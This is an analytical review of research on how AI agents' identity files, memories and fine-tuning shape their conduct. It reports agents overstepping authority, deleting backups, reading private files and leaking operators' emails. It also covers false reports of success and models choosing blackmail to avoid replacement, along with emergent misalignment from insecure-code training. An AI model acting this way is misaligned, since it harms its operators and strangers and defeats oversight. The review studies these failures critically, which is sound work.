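Feng and colleagues combined ten public datasets into a record of 148,335 agents on Moltbook, with about a million posts and three million comments from 27 January to 28 February 2026. They wanted to know whether agents write about the interests they declare. They treated each agent's public description as its declared persona, and used only the 32,915 agents whose description had at least 50 characters.

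Their test works as follows. A small language model converts each description and each post into a vector, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

sim(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

A score of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. The score has no natural cut-off for "on topic", so Feng and colleagues built a baseline by pairing each post and comment with the description of a randomly assigned agent. Any similarity in these pairs comes from what all Moltbook writing has in common, such as a tendency to talk about agents. The random pairs had a median similarity of 0.491, and 5% of them scored above 0.698. Feng and colleagues counted a post or comment as matching its author's persona only if its similarity to the author's own description exceeded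 0.698.

| | Tested | Above the threshold | Share | Expected from shuffled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 346,278 | 20,174 | 5.8% | 5% |
| Comments | 1,831,466 | 202,084 | 11.0% | 5% |

The last column matters because the test is designed so that 5% of random pairs pass. Posts matched their author's description barely more often than chance, while comments matched about twice as often as chance.

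Feng and colleagues' test does not justify their conclusion that declared interests do not drive the vast majority of agents' activity. A post has to beat 95% of random pairings to count, so many posts with a real but modest connection to the description will fail. The test also mainly measures subject matter. An agent whose profile describes a pirate could write about databases in pirate slang and score badly. Feng and colleagues also did not run the test on human users. Their claim that people, unlike agents, stick to their declared interests relies on psychological literature about motivation.

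They also looked for drift. For agents active for at least seven days, they calculated at the end of each day the average similarity between everything an agent had written so far and its description. The mean fell from 0.509 on the first day, slightly above the shuffled median, to 0.476 on the seventh, slightly below it. The fall is small compared with the differences between agents, which had a standard deviation of 0.176 on the fourth day. However, a running average understates any change because it includes the early posts, so the writing on day seven must have been further from the description than 0.476 suggests.

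In a second analysis, on approval from other agents, Feng and colleagues compared 9,214 agents' posts before and after each agent's most upvoted post. Mean similarity to the agent's description dropped from 0.345 to 0.256, and 71% of the agents moved away from their persona. They read this as a response to social reward. But similarity was falling over time anyway, so a split at almost any post might have shown a decline, and they report no comparison with an arbitrary split. Both averages are also far below the 0.491 for random pairs, which suggests that posts generally score lower than comments. If so, the main test's baseline, which mixes the two, is too demanding for posts and too lenient for comments.

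### Why these results differ

The three studies compared agents' writing with different things. Wilson and colleagues changed the identity file, which enters the model's context on every turn. Luo and colleagues used the operator's own tweets. Feng and colleagues used the public description, which the operator may have typed quickly while registering and the agent may never have read again. A weak connection with that description is therefore not evidence that agents ignore SOUL.md.

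Token-creation posts on Moltbook also distort the MoltNet figures. Many agents took part in a scheme called mbc-20, in which they created tokens by posting short blocks of code. These made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset and 96% of those on 9 February. Feng and colleagues do not mention removing them before testing similarity. Because this code looks almost nothing like an agent's profile, it could account for much of the poor result for posts and part of the apparent drift. It cannot directly explain the result for comments, which was better but still low. Some operators presumably told their agents to collect the tokens, and those agents would have strayed from their profiles because they were following instructions.

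An operator's settings also seem to determine how an agent writes more than what it does. The clearest effects in the Columbia experiment are on length, questions and disagreement, and an identity file can specify each of these in a sentence that applies to every text the agent produces. Choosing which communities to enter is closer to conduct. Each choice depends on what is in the feed at the time, and the agent with the most cautious rules ranged the most widely. One agent is not much evidence, but MJ Rathbun also followed its file in tone and broke it in conduct. Operators can learn little about how an agent will act, for example when a stranger rejects its code, from checking the tone of a few messages.

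### Removing the identity file

Later in 2026 two groups tested the identity file more directly, neither on Moltbook. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, placed coding assistants on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, and gave them no task. Each agent ran for thirty hours and kept notes in memory files, while its session and the island were reset every hour. The main group of thirteen ran on Claude Opus 4.7 with a SOUL.md, modelled on OpenClaw's, that described a curious character who gets bored easily. These agents climbed, built towers, laid out patterns, staged versions of bowling and basketball, and tested the island's physics.

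When Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without SOUL.md, the identity file, they saw no clear difference in the range of activities. The result is more striking because they had also cut the system prompt, from a page that began by calling the agent "a being living in your world" to little more than a pointer to its folder and the island's commands. But they could have missed a moderate effect, since they ran only five agents and analysed only which activities appeared in the agents' notes.

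Changing the model had a much more visible effect. Five agents on GPT-5.5 and five on Kimi K2.6 had the same full prompt and the same SOUL.md describing a curious character, but they took up a far narrower set of activities. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern. Each model ran in its own company's coding program, so that software may explain part of the difference.

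This is consistent with the Columbia experiment. The curious SOUL.md described roughly what Claude Opus 4.7 does anyway when nobody gives it a task, so removing the file changed little. Oracle's file specified nine-word remarks, while the model otherwise writes about ninety words. A setting determines more of an agent's behaviour the further it departs from what the model would have done without it. An operator who writes "be helpful and show initiative" may have had almost no effect on the agent's behaviour, even if the agent is helpful and shows a lot of initiative.

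The differences among the thirteen main agents are also a reason to be cautious about experiments with one agent per setting. All thirteen started with identical files on identical islands, and eight reached the highest point. Another never stepped onto a raised platform and spent most of its thirty hours arranging cubes into pictures.

### Swapping personas and memories

Operators set the identity file at the start, but the agent's notes accumulate afterwards. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They ran a closed social world of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona prompt and a memory it wrote itself. In one version they added a fifty-first agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then copied agents at saved points and swapped either the persona or the memory between the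 authoritarian agent and each of twenty ordinary agents in turn.

A set of forty tasks measured the results on a scale where 0 is the centre of the ordinary population and 1 is the authoritarian agent's most extreme reading.

| Persona | Memory | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian agent's | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary agent's | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian agent's | 0.90 |

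On these figures, giving an ordinary agent the authoritarian agent's memory moved it 59% of the way to the authoritarian one, and giving it the authoritarian persona moved it 53%. Alisch and colleagues describe both as about 60%, with a small advantage for memory. The two influences are not fully separate, because the authoritarian agent wrote the notes in its memory under its authoritarian persona, and they would reflect some of that persona.

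Alisch and colleagues also restarted the simulated world after swaps and observed the agents. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by then. An ordinary agent that received its memory and conversation history, but kept its own persona, took no action on the platforms for 24 hours, while an unaltered copy took 49 actions. In a few further swaps between agents, memory and history mostly determined how an agent communicated and what it wrote about, while swapping only the persona changed how active it was. These live tests involved six swapped agents, and all the swaps used one simulated world and one model. The twenty pairs in the main test also shared a single, deliberately extreme donor, and a milder character might leave much weaker traces in its notes.

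An agent's notes may soon influence its behaviour more than the page of settings it started with. If an agent has spent six weeks recording quarrels with maintainers, it may still be quite combative after its operator replaces its combative SOUL.md with a polite one, because the quarrels are still in its memory files.

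## How a described character or a narrow preference spreads to other behaviour

An operator's files mention only a handful of situations, and an agent soon meets others. One explanation of how it acts in these is that the model infers from a few described traits or examples what sort of person would fit them, and then acts as that person would. Researchers have good evidence for this in models trained further on chosen examples. The evidence that a text file such as SOUL.md works in the same way is more mixed.

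### From a line to a character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a detailed version of this explanation, which they credit to many earlier writers. A model is first trained to predict how documents continue, including stories, speeches and forum arguments. Predicting what a character says next requires some grasp of what that character wants and knows, so the trained model can continue text in the voice of very many characters. Later training makes one of them, a helpful assistant, the default. Any further description of the assistant, or example of its behaviour, then counts as evidence about which character the assistant is.

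In the notation of probability:

P(character | text) ∝ P(text | character) × P(character)

The middle term is how likely the text is, given such a character. The last term is how likely the character was before the text appeared.

Suppose a bicycle shop owner has an agent that orders parts and always accepts the first price a supplier quotes. The owner adds "Don't stand down" to SOUL.md. The same line appears in MJ Rathbun's identity file. The table uses invented numbers and includes only three characters.

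| Character | Likelihood before the line | Chance that a description of this character includes the line | Likelihood after the line | Chance of attacking a clerk by name in a public review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient professional | 90% | 1% | 30% | 0% |
| Hard bargainer | 8% | 15% | 40% | 1% |
| Someone who takes every refusal as an insult | 2% | 45% | 30% | 40% |

The owner was thinking only of the price of brake cables and had the hard bargainer in mind, and that character is now the most likely of the three. But the probability of the third character has also risen, from 2% to 30%, because writers use such words far more often for touchy people than for patient ones. If a clerk at a courier company politely refuses to refund a late delivery a week later, the chance that the agent publishes a review attacking the clerk, averaged over the three characters, is now about 12.4%, up from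 about 0.9%. The owner wrote nothing about couriers or reviews.

When we say that a model "infers" a character, we mean only that its output probabilities shift roughly as if it had done this calculation. No model contains such a table. The rest of the file also shifts these probabilities. If the owner had added "suppliers here expect to haggle", the line would have suited a patient professional quite well, and that character would have stayed more likely.

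### Training on insecure code

Most operators configure an agent only by writing text, but some pay a developer to fine-tune a model, which means training a copy of it further on examples the operator supplies. In February 2025 researchers reported that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far outside that task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reviews the original experiment and adds new ones.

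Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no comment. The model then wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new requests. The researchers also asked it questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded the answers for harm, and the researchers filtered out incoherent ones. On these selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, and the original GPT-4o never did. One answer suggested that a user who had had enough of her husband hire a hitman. The rate of harmful answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

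Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, where "emergent" refers to unexpected behaviour that appears only in sufficiently capable models. They compared the insecure-code models with three controls.

| Fine-tuning data | Similar broad misalignment? |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, given without comment to users who did not ask for it | Yes |
| Secure code | No |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | No, though the model then complies with such requests |
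| The same insecure code, requested by the user, for example for teaching | No |

The last control is the most informative because the model learns to write the same code, and only what the code implies about its author differs. Someone who slips a security hole into a stranger's program is probably malicious, but the author is probably a teacher if the code is for a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the intent the assistant appears to have in the training data, as well as on the content.

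Their later experiments fit less neatly with the idea that fine-tuning selects a character. They instructed GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue number sequences, which produced many numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned a model on 14,927 of the sequences. That model also gave harmful answers, but mainly to questions formatted like the training data. Asking the insecure-code models to answer in the form of Python code also raised their rate of harmful answers. A malicious person would presumably be malicious in any format, so if fine-tuning does select a character, it selects one whose behaviour depends heavily on cues in the question.

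Training on harmless data can also have odd effects. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds, and which then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the 1880s. Both behaviours fit a nineteenth-century author. Marks and colleagues also cite a model trained on many rewordings of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", without any examples of Pangolin doing so. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. The description was enough to produce the behaviour, although the model received it in training and not in a file.

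### Characters as directions inside the model

As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. If a narrow habit spreads through a character, some pattern in the activations should correspond to that character. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a pattern in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into features, each of which is a direction in the space of activations. From 2.1 million features, they picked about a thousand that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice. They then added each one to the original model's activations and observed the model's answers.

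Ten features stood out, and Wang and colleagues named the one with the strongest effect the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made them behave better. The feature is also active when users try to get round a model's safety training by asking the model to play a character. In a related experiment, researchers rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for bad answers, and the model then sometimes mentioned having a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning.

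This is fairly direct evidence that a character mediates the spread, but it is messier than the name "toxic persona" suggests, because several of the ten features relate to sarcasm and different training data activated different combinations of the ten features. Marks and colleagues add that the features researchers can interpret may disproportionately be those left over from the first round of training, which would make the evidence look more favourable to their theory than it is.

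For identity files, a related technique matters more. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, researchers can extract a "persona vector" for a trait from nothing more than a description of it. They collect the model's activations when it displays the trait and when it does not, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean(activations with the trait) − mean(activations without it)

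Adding a multiple of the vector v to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Marks and colleagues report that training data, system prompts and examples in the context move a model along the same vectors. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a similar direction for the default assistant character and reports that deliberate prompts and certain natural conversations push a model away from that character.

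So text and training can act on the same internal mechanisms, but that does not show how strongly one line in SOUL.md affects the model, or what the agent does as a result. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through thousands of examples that all encourage the same behaviour, while a page of text leaves the model unchanged and is only one part of the context. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect is uneven across questions even after fine-tuning, and that a model's activations before fine-tuning partly predict where it will appear. The spread seems to follow associations the model already has, which an operator cannot identify by reading the file.

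### The same effect without training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested whether text in the context can produce emergent misalignment by itself. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview eight pieces of reckless advice on finance or extreme sports, then asked it questions from a standard set of 64, most of them on other subjects. The share of misaligned answers was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when the advice appeared as earlier answers in a pattern for the model to continue than when it appeared as documents to consult. The gap hardly changed when the researchers kept only 35 questions with no connection to money, danger, health or crime.

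A further test with the financial advice varied the presentation and added an explicit request to keep the earlier text's style, attitude and decision rule.

| Presentation of the same advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Documents | 0% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| Log, with the request to continue in the same way | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same request | 68.0% |

Liu and colleagues found that harmful text had almost no effect when the model merely read it, but it did have an effect when the context presented it as conduct to continue. Harmless advice with the same request produced no misaligned answers, so the request alone was not the cause. They also report that an explicit persona description could replace the examples, which is the closest their study comes to testing an identity file.

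Grok 4.1 often continued in the manner of earlier answers that appeared to be its own, but rarely did so when the same words appeared as tool output. Kimi K2.5 showed only a weak difference between the two cases, and GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed none. If this holds for agents, an agent's own past posts could influence its character more than the web pages it reads, at least on some models.

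### Grok's posts of July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on the social network X. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI updated the software around Grok at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. Grok then posted replies with Nazi references, in some cases without being prompted to. Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* reports that the update was active for 16 hours and that xAI described it as independent of the underlying language model.

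xAI said that it had tested the instructions by ablation, which means taking parts out to see what changes. It blamed three passages, which Willison (2025) quotes. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to "reflect that in your response". The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to disregard its core values for the sake of an engaging answer, and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread. xAI said it had wanted neither result.

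None of the lines is an instruction to post antisemitic remarks. But a person who enjoys offending the politically correct and posts constantly on X is a recognisable type, and some people of that type do post such remarks. Character inference would explain the posts this way. Another possible explanation is that Grok followed the line about tone as an ordinary instruction, which in a thread full of hate speech would mean producing more hate speech. Musk gave an explanation of this kind when he called Grok "too compliant to user prompts". This explanation works less well for the posts that nobody had prompted.

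xAI's account also needs some caution, because the company was investigating itself and had reason to prefer a few bad lines to a bad model. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, notes that xAI had changed Grok's published instructions over the same holiday weekend. The new text told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* points out that outsiders know little about how xAI trains the model. The passages that Willison quotes give no rates, so the contribution of each line is unknown.

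A milder episode the same month is easier to interpret as inference by the model. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it searched X for Musk's. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI explained that the model had inferred it should align with the company or with Musk. xAI changed the system prompt in response.

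### Described characters and measured conduct

Experiments in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026) suggest that a described character usually affects other behaviour less than these episodes imply. Researchers gave the same system several character descriptions and changed nothing else. They asked a sceptical character and a warm one for feedback on a friend's weak novel, and for advice about a colleague who takes credit for the user's work. Both gave similar main recommendations, but the sceptical character, whose description presented humour as resistance to exploitation, added strategic precautions. The description of its humour therefore had a small effect on its workplace advice, but the study found no loss of correctness. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which *training* a model to be warm made it less accurate. The comparison covered only two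 characters and two questions, and it tested advice, not actions.

*The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) is better suited to testing whether a described character affects other behaviour. Its ten personas are personality descriptions of about eighty words each, such as quick and intuitive or methodical and thorough. The researchers left out orders such as "always read before talking", because obeying an order is no evidence that an agent infers behaviour from its description. They kept each description fixed and changed the story around the task. *Consistent but Biased* (2026), a study of personas in agents that make clinical decisions, summarises such comparisons as finding that the story explains several times more of the variation in behaviour than the persona does. The persona effects that carry over from one story to another come from descriptions whose words match actions the agent can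 take.

This counts against a strong version of character inference, in which a few traits determine how an agent behaves in every situation. It also fits the result from Cloos and colleagues, whose agents showed no clear change in their range of activities without a SOUL.md. But all these descriptions were mild. A line that is common among hostile people and rare among everyone else should have more effect than "methodical". It could also cause harm through a rare act that an average over many sessions would hide.

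*Consistent but Biased* also notes that a model's answers to personality questionnaires often do not match its behaviour. An operator therefore cannot rely on an agent's description of itself to learn what character a file has produced.

### Inference or obedience

The model in such cases may simply be obeying a badly written instruction. "Don't stand down" has no stated limits, so an agent that keeps contesting a clerk's decision is following its instructions. Liu and colleagues accept that ordinary instruction following would produce their main pattern, since a model that follows the conduct described to it does harm only when that conduct is harmful.

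Obedience does not explain the fine-tuning results, because the insecure-code data contained no instructions to praise tyranny or recommend a hitman. It is a plausible explanation when an operator configures an agent with text files, and in many cases the simpler one. If the agent is obeying an over-broad instruction, the operator can fix the problem by narrowing it. That may not work if the agent is acting out an unpleasant character, because the narrower instruction may still suggest that character.

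The bird names could be reused in an inexpensive test. A researcher could write an identity file that asks for nineteenth-century bird names and says nothing else about the period, then ask the agent how many states the United States has. An agent that was only obeying the file would answer "50". If agents with this file answered "38" more often than agents with a file asking for modern names, obedience could not explain the difference.

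To test conduct, a researcher could give one group of agents an order limited to its subject, such as "never accept a supplier's first price", and another group a character sketch of someone who bargains hard, without any order. The researcher would adjust the two texts until both groups bargained equally hard, and only then put the agents in situations unrelated to prices, such as a refused refund, a rejected piece of code or a request from the operator to stop work. If the agents only obey, the limited order should have no effect in those situations. If they infer a broader character from the text, the sketch should change their conduct there, and the order might too.

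A third group would get the sketch with the added sentence "this applies only to prices". If the behaviour persisted despite that sentence, it would be hard to attribute to obedience. Each version would need many agents, since agents with identical files can behave quite differently, and the test would have to be run on several models.

### Limiting the spread

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) bases a remedy on the control in which users asked for insecure code. It changes the training prompts so that they openly request the unwanted behaviour. For example, if the training data contain code that passes the supplied tests but fails on other inputs, the prompt asks for such code. The code is then evidence that the assistant follows requests, not that it cheats. In four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without substantially reducing the skills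 the training was meant to teach. The prompts that drew out the behaviour most strongly before training also reduced it most after training.

The protection has limits. A separate paper by Tan and others with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that models treated this way behaved normally without a system prompt or with one that asked for helpfulness and honesty. But the prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back fairly easily, and "You write insecure code" and even "You write secure code" did so to some degree. An innocent line in a configuration could therefore bring back the unwanted character.

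Developers can retrain a model that fine-tuning has misaligned. Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that was misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%, although that model still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. When they mixed good and bad training examples, mild misalignment appeared with 25% bad health advice or 75% bad code. The "toxic persona" feature became more active with only 5% bad data, so monitoring it could give developers an early warning.

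Operators who only write text cannot use any of these methods. The closest tested remedy for them is from Liu and colleagues, who added a system message stating that a block of text was untrusted evidence. Prompts that invited the model to continue in the style of the harmful text produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time without the message, and none with it in all four conditions, each with 105 answers. They did not test the message against attackers who adapt to it. An operator could similarly tell the agent in AGENTS.md to treat its old logs as a record of what happened, not as an example of how to behave.

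The theory also suggests giving a reason for each trait. "Don't accept a first price, because our suppliers expect to haggle, and be easy-going about everything else" would fit a much more pleasant person than "Don't stand down". None of these studies measured whether such an explanation in an identity file changes an agent's behaviour.

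## What agents do when instructions are vague or conflict

Even an agent that interprets its instructions exactly as the operator meant them will face situations the instructions do not cover, because the operator writes them before knowing which emails will arrive, which tools will fail and who will make requests. Adding instructions helps only up to a point. Each new rule can conflict with existing ones, and OpenClaw cuts off files that are too long.

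Suppose a choir secretary has an agent that handles the choir's mail. The secretary has configured it to keep the membership records tidy, answer promptly, and not disturb the secretary during working hours. During those hours, a man writes that his wife has left the choir and asks the agent to delete everything about her.

The agent has to decide what "tidy" covers, since taking a name off a mailing list is much less serious than erasing three years of fee records. If it asks first, it must either disturb the secretary or keep the man waiting, and the configuration does not specify which of those two rules takes priority. It also does not specify whether a member's husband can give such an order. Whatever the agent does, including nothing, it will be deciding questions that the secretary never considered. Its decisions come from the model's training, the framework's defaults and perhaps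 the character suggested by the rest of the configuration.

### Harmful acts from harmless-looking configurations

*CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) searched for configurations that contain no harmful request but still lead an agent to do harm. It used the 473 most downloaded skills from ClawHub, a public repository. A skill is an add-on file that tells an OpenClaw-style agent when and how to use an outside service, such as a calendar or a loudspeaker. A language model proposed two to five harmful acts for each skill, such as turning a loudspeaker up to an unsafe volume. Removing the mildest acts left 1,590.

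For each act, an automated search started from a freshly installed agent and edited its files. The search was told to keep the edits realistic and not to request the act or use manipulation. It ran each version of the agent with simulated tools. Another model judged both whether the agent had committed the act and how unsafe the run was, so that an act the simulated user had approved would not count. The search stopped at its first success or after 125 configurations.

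| Severity of the act (out of 5) | Acts tested | Share for which the search found a configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 810 | 33.8% |
| 4 | 718 | 44.7% |
| 5 | 62 | 45.2% |
| All | 1,590 | 39.2% |

At least one act succeeded for 75.1% of the skills. A separate judge checked the successful configurations for direct instructions to commit the act and for tricks such as hidden commands, and rated 8.2% of them as malicious. A careful operator might still have thought a configuration that passed was unwise.

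These percentages show what is possible but do not measure how often it happens. The search targeted a particular harmful act and needed only one success in up to 125 attempts. An operator usually writes one configuration and is not trying to cause that act. The simulated tools may also have behaved differently from real ones. However, a failed search does not prove that no configuration would produce the act.

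Nöther and colleagues also conclude that a misconfigured agent is a substantially greater risk than one attacked from outside. Their search succeeded for 38.2% of a subset of 309 acts, compared with 7.8% for commands hidden in tool output and 1.3% for direct requests. But they describe no comparable search for the best hidden command, so the number of attempts may explain much of the difference.

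Across skills, agents sometimes interpreted incomplete or ambiguous instructions in an extreme way without checking what the user meant. As a result, some deleted files or messages in bulk when the user had not explicitly asked them to.

Failed tool use also caused harm. In mild cases, the agent reported success despite errors. In more serious cases, it sent a message to the wrong person and then made the problem worse by sending many follow-up emails.

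When a user's instruction conflicted with a safety procedure in a skill or tool description, agents frequently followed the user without mentioning the conflict. One agent retrieved a description with a warning against a command and a safer alternative, then ran the unsafe command anyway.

Harmful acts were more likely in scheduled runs than when a user gave the task directly, because agents tended not to contact the user for confirmation. Of the successful configurations, 68.7% included a change to the file that controls scheduled runs. That figure also depends on how often the search chose to change that file, so it is weaker evidence than it looks.

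### How often agents go beyond a task

Two benchmarks come closer to measuring frequency, although neither samples ordinary use. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on harmless requests. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two files are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old backup with the only copy of the login details for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the rubbish and ask about the rest, but three of the four agents destroyed the backup.

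*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. Each task consists of the user's instruction, the criteria for completion, and a list of acts that the instruction does not authorise. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post there from the user's account. The researchers ran every task on four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs.

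The agents committed at least one listed act in 19.2% of the runs. The rate among the 24 combinations ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% and did not correlate with how many tasks the agent completed. In one run, a user wanted this quarter's target figure from the agent's workspace. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home directory outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps before finishing the task.

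Overall, agents overstepped at almost the same rate with low reasoning effort (19.3%) as with high effort (19.1%). In 91 matched pairs of tasks, the rate was 17.9% when the unauthorised act would directly harm safety or privacy and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that chance could explain. In a further 87 pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when the researchers had planted malicious instructions (17.6%), perhaps because developers have put more work into making agents resist attacks than into making them recognise the limits of an ordinary request.

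Zhang and colleagues' data do not support their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. They built every task, directly or indirectly, from a known incident and added a pressure towards the same mistake, so the rate for everyday tasks could be far lower. But they counted only the oversteps listed for each task, so the true rate for these tasks could be higher.

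It makes sense to call an act overreach only if the agent could have done the job without it, so both benchmarks keep a permitted route open. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) does the same in 648 further tasks. In these, the permitted route is sufficient but laborious, and there is also a tempting shortcut that the user has not authorised.

### Whose instructions count

Developers generally train their models to put the developer's own rules first, then those of whoever deploys the model, then those of the person in the conversation. The model should treat text from emails, web pages and tools only as information. This order fits a company's customer service bot well. It fits a personal agent less well, because the operator is usually both the deployer and the main user, and strangers can reach the agent through the same channels the operator uses.

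An agent can follow any such order of priority only if it knows who is speaking. Shapira and colleagues argue that current agents have no reliable way to tell, because instructions and information reach the model as text in a single context. OpenClaw's system prompt identifies the operator, but the model cannot check whether a message really comes from that person. The agents tended to satisfy whoever spoke most urgently, most recently or most forcefully.

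This explains much of what the agent Ash did when it wiped its email to delete a single message. The researcher who wanted the message deleted was not Ash's operator. She had asked Ash to keep a made-up password secret, and Ash had agreed. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash got her approval twice before resetting the account.

The reset removed the email setup from Ash's own machine, and the operator had to reinstall it by hand. Ash had reported the secret deleted, but the message was still in the mailbox at the email provider. Ash had asked for confirmation, as a cautious agent should, but from someone who had no authority to approve the loss of the operator's email.

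Another researcher without authority over Ash got it to hand over the operator's emails. He rejected Ash's suggestions for a technical problem and accused it of violating privacy, and Ash apologised. He then said that time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the day before. Ash gave him a file with 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and later the text of nine emails.

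The agents refused some requests. One declined to forge the sender of an email, no matter how the researcher reframed the request, and another would not alter stored messages. But their refusals depended more on how suspicious a request looked than on who made it. An agent called Jarvis refused to give out a social security number, then disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email containing it. Another agent, Doug, refused to arrange a meeting with its operator but revealed the operator's private email address in the process.

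A researcher also asked both Doug and an agent called Mira to move a file. The two had the same operator and ran on the same model, but Doug refused and Mira complied. When they later compared their responses in a shared channel, Mira asked the operator whether it should be more like Doug, so evidently nothing the operator had written settled the question.

However, these agents rarely began anything unprompted and usually asked for instructions. This is some reason to doubt that the reckless scheduled runs in CONTRA are typical, though faulty scheduling may have played a part. But the agents were poor at judging when to ask. Some turned brief requests into permanent background processes with no stopping point, and reported success.

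### Goals that meet an obstacle

An operator may also give an agent an ordinary goal without foreseeing the obstacles to it. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of such situations under the name agentic misalignment. The tests placed models in fictional companies, where an agent might learn that someone planned to replace it or that an executive's agenda conflicted with its goal, and many models resorted to blackmail.

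Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*. The Decoder reports rates of 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Many models also chose blackmail when there was no conflict over goals, for example when the company was replacing the agent only for performance reasons. Some of them argued that their own survival was in the company's interest. The threat of replacement was sometimes enough to lead to blackmail, so the tests are only partly about how agents respond to obstacles to their goals.

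The scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic partly concedes this. In the most extreme one, an agent could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and most models were willing to take actions that led to his death. Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic as calling that setup "extremely contrived" and even less probable than the basic blackmail scenario, which implies that the basic scenario is improbable too. The 96% blackmail rate in one constructed situation still shows that a model could blackmail someone without being instructed to, and the scenario's realism matters less for that conclusion. The rate can't be used to estimate how often operators' agents will blackmail anyone.

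Newer models do much better on this test, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in it. However, Anthropic found that training on prompts very similar to the test can reduce blackmail without improving behaviour in a separate assessment, so a perfect score may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other situations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and helping with fraud.

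### What developers report about overreach

Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document that describes its abilities and safety test results. Several cards from 2026 cover agents that exceed their task. In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 showed more "overly agentic behavior" than its predecessor when operating a computer, though not enough to affect the release decision. Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 reports that reckless and destructive actions had fallen substantially compared with Opus 4.7. In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* reported that the related model Mythos 5 still sometimes took such actions in service of a user's goals.

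In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* adds that Astra is significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or take excessive access.

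These are a developer's tests of its own product, and they can change. In September, OpenAI (2026) added results from updated versions of some alignment evaluations to Astra's system card. Also, a score of zero on one test does not show how the model behaves when it meets a different kind of limit.

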